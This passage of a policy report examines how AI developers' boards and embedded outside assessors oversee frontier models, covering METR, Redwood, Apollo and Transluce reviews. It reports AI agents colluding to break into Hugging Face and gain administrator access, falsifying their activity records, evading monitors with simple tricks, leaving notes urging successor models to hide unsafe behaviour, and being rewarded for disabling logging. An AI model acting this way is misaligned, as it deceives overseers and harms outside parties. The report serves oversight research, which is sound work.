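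"Independent challenge" means that somebody can question management's decisions. OpenAI got only half marks because its chief executive can bypass the Safety Advisory Group.

These scores measure what companies promise in their published frameworks. A company might do more than it publishes, or fail to do what it has published. OpenAI's 90% reflects a framework that describes a committee with strong powers, but it doesn't measure how well the committee uses them. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company with the second-highest governance score. The researchers disclosed this and published the reasons for every score, so others can check them.

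The frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI give less detail about who makes decisions. Google DeepMind's referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Meta's explained more clearly how the company makes release decisions and mentioned a leadership team. xAI's was vague, and the company released its Grok 4 model without the safety document it had promised. At the time, outsiders could not have worked out from xAI's publications how it made that decision.

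Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, which could help a board check what management tells it. Internal auditors examine how a company manages its risks and report directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that these auditors could review safety committees, release approvals and the procedures for escalating concerns. An internal auditor might have found out whether news of the early failures at OpenAI had reached the Safety and Security Committee. The outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November 2026 mainly examine its models and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

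The EU's code of practice already requires companies that sign it to assign someone to check their risk management and report the results to the board, but it does not specify how often. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company that audited its release procedure once a year could release three models between audits. More frequent audits would cost more and take up more of safety staff's time.

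### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board shows that people outside a company can publish reasoned decisions about its actions. The board reviews how Meta treats posts and accounts on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Its members do not work for Meta, and Meta funds the trust that pays for the board. Meta must follow the board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's wider recommendations but must respond to them publicly.

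The board's best-known case began when Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not include indefinite suspensions. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. The published decision describes the posts, the rules that Facebook applied, the arguments on each side and the views of a minority of members. An outsider can reconstruct far more of this decision than of the release of Astra.

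Even so, the board had to get many of its facts from Facebook. It asked 46 questions; Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Facebook would not tell the board how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. The board published this, so readers could at least see what information Facebook had withheld.

The board could list only the gaps it knew about. Facebook's cross-check programme gave prominent users' posts extra review before any removal. Facebook had told the board that the programme affected only "a small number of decisions". After leaked documents showed that it covered millions of users, Facebook admitted that it should not have used that phrase. An AI safety board that relied on a developer's answers could be misled in the same way.

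The Oversight Board's job is also easier in one respect, because anyone could read Trump's posts and form an opinion. An outsider can't judge how dangerous an AI model is without test results that the developer may have good reason to keep secret. The board has no say over whether Meta releases an AI model.

### The case for closed boardrooms

Companies have good reasons to keep board discussions confidential. Directors need to hear bad news early, and managers who expect the public to read their words may become as guarded as the Federal Reserve's members did. Boards may also have to discuss unfixed security flaws or privileged legal advice. For a listed company such as Anthropic, news of a delayed model could move the share price, and American securities rules restrict whom the company can tell before it tells the public.

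But secrecy also causes problems for the companies themselves. OpenAI complained in November 2026 that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It said pausing work on its most capable models in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). If every developer published what its board had required before a release, OpenAI could better judge whether the others were taking similar precautions.

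Most of the arguments for confidentiality concern what people say in meetings. They don't justify hiding whether a committee reviewed a model, what standard it applied or which conditions it imposed. A committee could publish these facts after the model's release without naming anyone who disagreed or describing an unfixed flaw. It could also list the questions management failed to answer, as the Oversight Board did.

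OpenAI could start by disclosing safety decisions in the report on its progress towards its mission, which its memorandum with California requires it to publish at least once a year. In September 2026, before the first report was due, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include when and how the committee had delayed or halted releases. Kolter has already told a court about two delays. Without revealing what any director said, OpenAI could name the models and explain what it changed before releasing them.

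## What have assessors working inside AI companies been allowed to see?

A company's directors learn about its AI models mostly from its managers, and embedded assessors can check some of what those managers say. Outside researchers carried out three embedded assessments at frontier AI developers between March and August 2026, one at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. In November, OpenAI announced agreements for four more.

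Before 2026, outsiders had mostly tested models over an internet connection. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company let testers try early versions of a model before its release, in some cases without the usual safety protections. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

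OpenAI sometimes asked outsiders to review its methods instead. Before releasing gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone could download and retrain, it retrained them itself to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Outside assessors spent several weeks examining the method and the results. OpenAI changed the procedure in response, and published which of their suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

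Tests like these reveal little about how a company uses its own models. Developers increasingly let AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) write code, run experiments and test other models. Whether that is safe depends on what the agents can access, which of their actions another system checks, and whether anyone reads the warnings. These arrangements change constantly, so a copy made for outside testers may soon be out of date.

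### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026 METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside Anthropic could evade the company's monitoring system, which checks their activity for harmful behaviour. One METR staff member worked at Anthropic for three weeks and attacked part of that system to look for weaknesses.

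The assessor found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitors that watch agent activity. The monitors missed some kinds of activity altogether, and basic tricks reliably fooled them on other kinds, even after a warning about those tricks. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, according to Charnock and colleagues.

Direct testing was valuable here because a company's own figures can be accurate but misleading. Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80% for its monitors. But a catch rate normally covers only the activity that a monitor examines, so it doesn't account for agents whose actions never reach the monitor.

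One person working for three weeks could cover only some of the monitors. METR's published account also doesn't mention a test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, such as whether the alarm reaches a person in time to prevent harm. Anthropic has acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated this stage. METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a follow-up.

METR included the results in a wider report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies answered a detailed questionnaire about their models, internal use of AI and monitoring, and their answers included information they had not published. A questionnaire allows several companies to be compared with little effort, but METR could test only Anthropic's answers against a live system.

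### The Hugging Face investigation

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal cyber test. According to Not For Private Gain, the test involved roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

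OpenAI uses monitors that check agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these cyber tests. The company has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic goes unmonitored. Even if that figure is right, it is a poor measure of the danger, because the unmonitored traffic can include the riskiest work. OpenAI later extended its monitoring requirements to more of its training and testing.

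METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved during the incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR sent two people and another nonprofit sent one, and that OpenAI at first gave them two days on site. After seeing early drafts of their report, OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days. The investigators used these visits to ask how OpenAI had compiled the data, and they also obtained a fuller set of transcripts.

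The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. Three people working six eight-hour days would each have had to read more than two entries a second to finish them all, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

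The investigators concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the test's scoring system worked. This matters beyond this incident because other research had found that an earlier OpenAI model became more interested in earning rewards during training. A model with that tendency may do something harmful to get a good score, even if it doesn't want to harm anyone.

The transcripts were unreliable in ways that reading more of them would not have fixed. The investigators estimated that the transcripts omitted about 10% of the agents' activity because some test environments had restarted or stopped early. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, they found that agents had used techniques to make the record differ from what the agents had actually done.

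The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, so they had to rely on OpenAI for much of their evidence. They were also studying the agents, not the managers. Their work helps explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it does not address the decision to let the tests continue after the earlier warnings.

### A second review at OpenAI

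METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them escorted on site and gave them devices that never left the building.

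METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. They also found a way OpenAI's coding agents might get around security restrictions and act with all of the user's permissions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. The findings described the monitoring system as it existed on or before 21 July, at least three months before the summary came out. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise, and nobody had independently established whether the expanded version was better.

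### The September pledges

Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured cyber tests, and in August the press reported a comparable breach by one of Meta's models. By September, the heads of several companies publicly supported having assessors work inside AI companies.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. They would have "ongoing access", with desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessment teams. He considered them essential for checking that developers follow their stated safety practices.

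On 12 September Sam Altman similarly promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea in general terms but made no comparable commitment, according to Charnock and colleagues.

Amodei's pledge is easier to check because it specifies equipment, permissions and a continuing presence. Altman's phrase doesn't specify which kind of employee's access the evaluators would get, and a safety researcher, a sales manager and a chief scientist may have very different access.

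Anthropic has chosen Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, for its own programme. The value of that choice will depend on whether Faculty's staff get the permissions and continuing access that Amodei described.

### What should an assessor be able to see?

Charnock and colleagues published the most detailed answer in September. For some questions, they want assessors to have the same access as senior alignment researchers, not just the access given to staff who do similar risk work. Assessors would still not see everything. Someone studying how AI agents are monitored should be able to read the monitoring code, but would have no reason to read customer contracts.

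They recommend combining three sources of evidence, which they call infrastructure, personnel and documentation. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a company would notice an agent copying files that it should not touch. The written policy may require an alert for any such attempt. A harmless trial on the live system may show that no alert reached a person. An engineer may then explain that a filter recently added to reduce false alarms also discards most of the real ones. An assessor who had seen only the policy would have concluded that the company was well protected.

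The paper recommends that assessments cover at least three subjects. These include the monitoring of internal agents, which METR had already shown to be feasible, and whether security controls would contain an agent if the monitors failed. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tested this containment, although METR and Redwood's later report on OpenAI identified one weakness in such controls.

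The third subject is whether models are aligned throughout training, which outsiders can't establish by testing only the finished model. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An undesirable habit may be visible in an early checkpoint but not in later ones, either because training removed it or because the model learned to express it in ways that look more innocent. In one study of OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Researchers who saw only one checkpoint would have missed this increase.

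How long assessors should stay is harder to decide. A fixed period is easy to plan, but the Hugging Face investigation shows that a company can badly underestimate the time needed. A flexible period lets assessors stay until they have answered the agreed questions, but they and the company may disagree about when that is. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence.

Where this isn't yet possible, they suggest flexible reviews at regular intervals, with extra ones after a serious incident or a major change in a model's abilities. Each way of choosing the date has weaknesses:

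- If the company decides when to invite assessors, it may do so when it expects a favourable report.
- Regular visits are easy to compare with each other, but staff know when to tidy up.
- Visits triggered by an incident depend on the company telling the assessors about it.
- Surprise visits give a better picture of normal practice, but they cost more to arrange and may interrupt important work.

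The main objection to continuous assessment is that few organisations are qualified to do it, and anyone who works permanently inside one developer is unavailable to test another's models. Charnock and colleagues hope that demand will increase the supply of assessors. They rely mainly on experience in other industries and on the first short engagements at AI companies, so there is no direct evidence yet of how much more a permanent team would find.

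### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. California sued the company that week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI said the assessments would also support its commitments under the White House accord.

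Each organisation is investigating a different question. Apollo Research is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods used to control them or their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The concern about successors has some basis, because OpenAI found during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol that the model had begun leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

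Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a proposal Apollo Research published six weeks earlier, contains the same four claims, so Apollo got to ask the questions it wanted. Apollo had also called for "persistent, deep access", but the pilot lasts four months.

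METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results, so a badly designed reward can teach the model to cheat. METR can set its own priorities and design experiments within that run. METR had proposed a much broader survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". The two have also provisionally agreed on another review of monitoring, but they have not agreed on what it will cover.

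Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation, and what they miss. This is worth doing because such tests can miss serious problems. Researchers at Anthropic studied a model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, but the company's automated tests did not identify it as severely misaligned.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. This work is closer to technical assistance than to outside scrutiny, and a post on the blog thezvi compared it to contract work.

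The table combines the terms in OpenAI's announcement with those that the assessors and the press have described.

| Assessor | Length and staff | Materials | Access to employees | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Employees selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Only agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI can withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
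| METR | First phase covers one training run | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, monitoring records | Not among the forms of access listed for METR | Other training runs; scope of the second review undecided |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Researchers who can explain the tests, with OpenAI's prior approval | OpenAI decides on requests for more; no published results on internal-only models |
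| Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers are the main users of its work | "Deep access" is undefined |

These agreements allow for much more work than the three earlier assessments, which totaled at most about 65 person-days on site, assuming everyone was present throughout. Apollo's six people could put in about 500 person-days over four months if they all work full time. The extra time gives assessors a chance to follow up on surprising findings, though it doesn't guarantee better access.

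### Is this employee-level access?

Many AI safety researchers quickly said that OpenAI's new safety program wasn't enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the internal Slack messages where OpenAI staff discuss their work. She thought interviews were important because employees can point out what outsiders have overlooked (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

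Under the rules for Apollo, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches an assessor, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who would rather raise a serious concern with an outsider than with a manager might well say nothing.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were among the strongest critics. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why the auditors had to do this after Altman's public commitment.

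The three dismissed employees had worked closely with outside investigators, and Balesni's account fits the published terms, under which OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests. Still, having just lost their jobs, they may judge OpenAI harshly. OpenAI reportedly said the dismissals were over improper information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the company was right, current staff may now be more cautious about what they tell assessors.

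OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models.

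OpenAI also says it fitted the access to the needs of each assessment, which is reasonable and addresses part of the criticism. A team judging a set of tests needs the tests, the results and the models, but it may not need the rest of the company's code. Even an employee often works on a single training run. An assessor with a narrow subject can therefore still have employee-level access, provided they can investigate that subject as freely as an employee could.

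The November terms also fail this version of the test. An OpenAI researcher would not normally need permission to ask a colleague about a shared project, or have to work without access to the company's messages. METR wrote in October that assessors should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce had agreed to the terms and had no obvious reason to understate the access they gave.

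The agreements may still prove to be a first phase, as OpenAI says they are. Nathan Calvin, who criticised METR's scope as extremely narrow, thought the collaborations reasonable if they led to broader ones. Transluce has promised to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so outsiders can judge whether the limits did any harm. If the next agreements let assessors approach any employee who works on their subject and read the relevant messages, OpenAI will be much closer to keeping Altman's promise.

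### Who is examining release decisions?

Of the three completed assessments, two tested monitoring and one investigated an attack. None set out to examine how a developer decides to release a model. The November agreements also mainly cover models and safeguards. The post on thezvi objected that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which Amodei had given as the purpose of embedded evaluators.

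Their findings could still affect a release. If Apollo found that training had rewarded subversion, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would presumably want to know before recommending that model for release. But Apollo could make that finding without learning what the group did about it.

Transluce's pilot comes closest to observing the decision, because its staff will see documentation for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Transluce could check whether OpenAI had claimed more than the test results supported. It still might not find out who accepted the argument, what doubts they had heard or whether a launch date affected them.

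The assessment planned for early 2027 could go further. OpenAI says it and Transluce intend it to last about eight weeks and to include "information on how evaluation results inform model release decisions". Transluce describes a more complete assessment of the alignment tests, with broader and deeper access, but doesn't mention release decisions in its announcement and says the details are not final.

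"Information" could mean a manager's presentation of the official procedure, which would add little to what OpenAI has already published. It could also mean dated records of an actual decision. Charnock and colleagues list such records and board minutes among useful documents, and suggest that assessors attend meetings to see whether decisions follow the written process.

A good test would be to choose a model that OpenAI has already released and follow one worrying result through the company. Transluce could check whether the result appeared in the report to the Safety Advisory Group, what the group recommended, and what the chief executive knew when he made the decision. It could then ask the people who ran the original test whether the report described their concerns fairly.

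Any findings from this work will take time. The six-week pilot was due to start in early December 2026, so it should end in mid-January. Apollo has not said when its four months begin, but they would last until mid-March even if they had started on the day of the announcement.

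## How free are observers to report what they find?

A company can stop an assessor's finding at several points without anyone lying. It may choose an assessor who is unlikely to look hard. Its staff may be afraid to explain what the assessor has found. Its lawyers may remove the evidence from the report, and its managers may ignore the rest.

### Who chooses and pays the assessors?

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own assessors. Even a well-chosen assessor who hopes to be chosen again has a reason to be tactful. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

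Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work of Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, according to CNBC (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that independent evaluation has no settled funding system, and said the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments.

Accenture also does other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two announced a multi-year partnership, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models and help large companies adopt them. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic's fee, but helping clients adopt Claude gives it a reason to avoid telling them that Claude is dangerous.

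The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has set minimum conditions for embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues draw on these conditions to recommend that assessors keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties and payments that depend on the result. Accenture's partnership is hard to reconcile with the recommendation on commercial ties. In a public letter issued in September, evaluators also asked for independent control of findings, along with broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter.

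A possible takeover can also create a conflict of interest. thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests some independence, but a company that might receive another such offer has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. It could afford this because it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But METR still needs companies to give it access. METR and Redwood Research admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings, but the report may still have been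 softened somewhat, even though METR was not paid for it.

A shared fund would solve only part of the problem, because each company could still choose whom to admit. Someone other than the companies would have to assign the assessors, or at least decide who qualifies. In June 2026 the EU AI Office was still asking experts, in its *Call for participants* (2026), what independence requirements to set for outside evaluators under the code of practice.

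### Who controls the report?

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. However, two unnamed people told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

The companies feared that assessors would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the companies discussed having employees watch the assessors at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

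Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that returning evaluators control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

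Much of the Reuters account is consistent with these replies. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some reports, and OpenAI's denial would still be true if it had removed large parts of a report. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. How restrictive that is depends on what the company may call confidential.

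On 15 October Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

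METR is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom after that review. A trial period is understandable, but it gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic in its report.

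The terms of five assessments show how much publication rights can vary, even for the same assessor.

| Assessment | Who decides whether to publish | What the company can remove | Whether assessors can disclose redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic must approve | Anything, by withholding approval | Only with approval |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | METR | Narrowly defined confidential material | Yes, and METR can dispute them |
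| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | METR and Redwood | Any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms | Yes |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | METR and Redwood, but only a broad summary | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo | Confidential material, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

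The right to disclose redactions matters because readers can allow for a gap only if they know about it. In the review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood couldn't independently tell readers what kind of gaps there were, though CNA reports that they expected more transparency in future.

Other changes leave no visible gap in the text. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A company should be able to correct an assessor's mistakes, but moving a finding from the first page to the twentieth may mean that far fewer readers notice it. Publishing the company's comments beside the report would let readers see which changes it requested.

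Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings altogether as long as the public was told the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part. But the company would be most likely to use the clause when the findings were bad, and some people might be reassured just to learn that an assessment had taken place.

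### One finding under Apollo's terms

Apollo plans to publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. One will cover whether training encouraged models to subvert human control, and the other will cover tests, internal use and detection.

Maya, an Apollo assessor, examines 400 records from a training run. In 12 of them, the model switched off the tool that logged its actions and still received full marks, so training had rewarded it for escaping supervision. Maya asks an engineer on OpenAI's approved list about this. He says his team noticed the fault in the spring but left it alone because fixing it would have delayed the run by ten days.

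Apollo drafts a report that sets out its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for one of Apollo's conclusions. For example, OpenAI might ask Apollo to remove the description of the training tasks, and perhaps the figures, if they would help a rival. OpenAI cannot object to a conclusion simply because it makes the company look bad.

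Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. For example, the published report might state that training sometimes rewarded the model for disabling supervision, and that OpenAI had removed the figures showing how often. Readers would learn that the fault was real, but not whether it occurred in 300 or 30,000 of every million attempts.

Apollo and OpenAI could also disagree about whether a redaction is legitimate. The 3% figure, for example, is embarrassing and arguably confidential. Apollo's public summary of the terms, which thezvi quotes, doesn't specify who would decide. An independent referee who had signed a confidentiality agreement could settle the dispute without revealing the figure.

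The engineer's story is harder to publish. Apollo cannot use information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Maya therefore asks OpenAI to confirm that the team knew about the fault in the spring. If OpenAI declines, she can look for other proof, such as a dated entry in the list of known bugs. But she may not have access to that list, and OpenAI may refuse to show it to her.

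Without an attestation or independent proof, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to attest to something, and explain how this limits its conclusions. An alert reader might guess that something had gone unreported, but nobody could cite the report as evidence that OpenAI had knowingly continued the run.

A good argument for this rule is that the engineer may have misunderstood what happened or be repeating gossip. Journalists look for a second source for the same reason, but they can publish without the company's confirmation and usually try to protect the person who talked. When Maya requests an attestation, OpenAI learns that somebody has told her about the delay. If only a few approved employees knew about it, managers could probably work out who told her. The engineer may foresee this and say nothing.

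### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Their case would give an engineer like Maya's a reason to be careful.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how OpenAI investigated a leak about its Astra model. On 1 September, The Information had reported that the model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones.

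OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside researcher about the designs of its models. Balesni said investigators identified the outsider as Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help analyse the Hugging Face attack. Security officers found on the researchers' phones that some of them had used disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

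OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it described a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed in an open letter, and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason it fired them.

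All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, but each describes a different explanation from OpenAI:

- Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added.
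- Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal that companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he had first removed the company's secrets.
- Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to her, she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

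Nobody has publicly established whether any of the three leaked anything. OpenAI has not published its evidence or explained what the further breach of trust was. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning, but the timing and his own account can't prove that. It is also possible that the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because they were troublesome. An independent person with access to the investigation file could examine these questions without publishing the secrets in it.

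Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations. That is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with OpenAI, which says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Still, employees know that the company fired someone whose job included talking to METR, and they don't know exactly what he did wrong.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. The rules could state which subjects employees may discuss and provide an approved channel for private conversations. The company could promise not to punish employees for anything they say within the rules, in addition to any legal protection for whistleblowers. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

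Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies promise not to sue assessors for work done in good faith within the agreed scope. They also want confidentiality agreements to let individual assessors report serious dangers or wrongdoing to the authorities, with protection against retaliation from the developer and their own employer.

### Who has to respond?

METR did not publicly describe any formal escalation procedure for its first assessment at Anthropic. Anthropic still fixed one bug, which left the work of subordinate AI agents unmonitored, within 24 hours of hearing about it. But that fix was presumably easy, and a company may respond very differently if a finding means retraining a model or postponing its release.

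If the assessor has to report to a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, at least someone outside the team whose work is criticised learns of the finding and is accountable for dealing with it. But that employee may want to play down the problem, or may lack the authority to impose an expensive solution. If he had decided not to fix the fault that Maya found, reporting it to him would achieve little.

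A board body can overrule management. Assessors could take serious concerns to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This works only if the body is independent and the agreement defines which concerns it must hear. Assessors also have to know that management has failed to act, and Charnock and colleagues point out that those who have left the company may not discover this until their next review.

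If a company disputes a finding or refuses to act on it, a government agency may be able to investigate further or require a fix, provided the law gives it those powers. Charnock and colleagues would reserve reporting to the government for exceptional cases, such as possible lawbreaking or an imminent threat to safety. They acknowledge that companies may be less willing to admit assessors who can report them, and that a rule allowing such reports may be hard to introduce while assessments are voluntary.

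The three forms of escalation can work in sequence if each has a deadline. Maya might give the senior employee two weeks to respond before she goes to the board. An urgent danger would justify going to both at once.

Even with all of this, the public does not learn what the company did. The published reply that Charnock and colleagues want would provide that information, especially if it also explained why the company had rejected any important recommendations. Regular progress updates would follow. In the invented case, OpenAI would have to say whether it had corrected the training task and whether it had checked the model for lasting effects. It could also defend itself, perhaps by showing that it had discarded the affected model.

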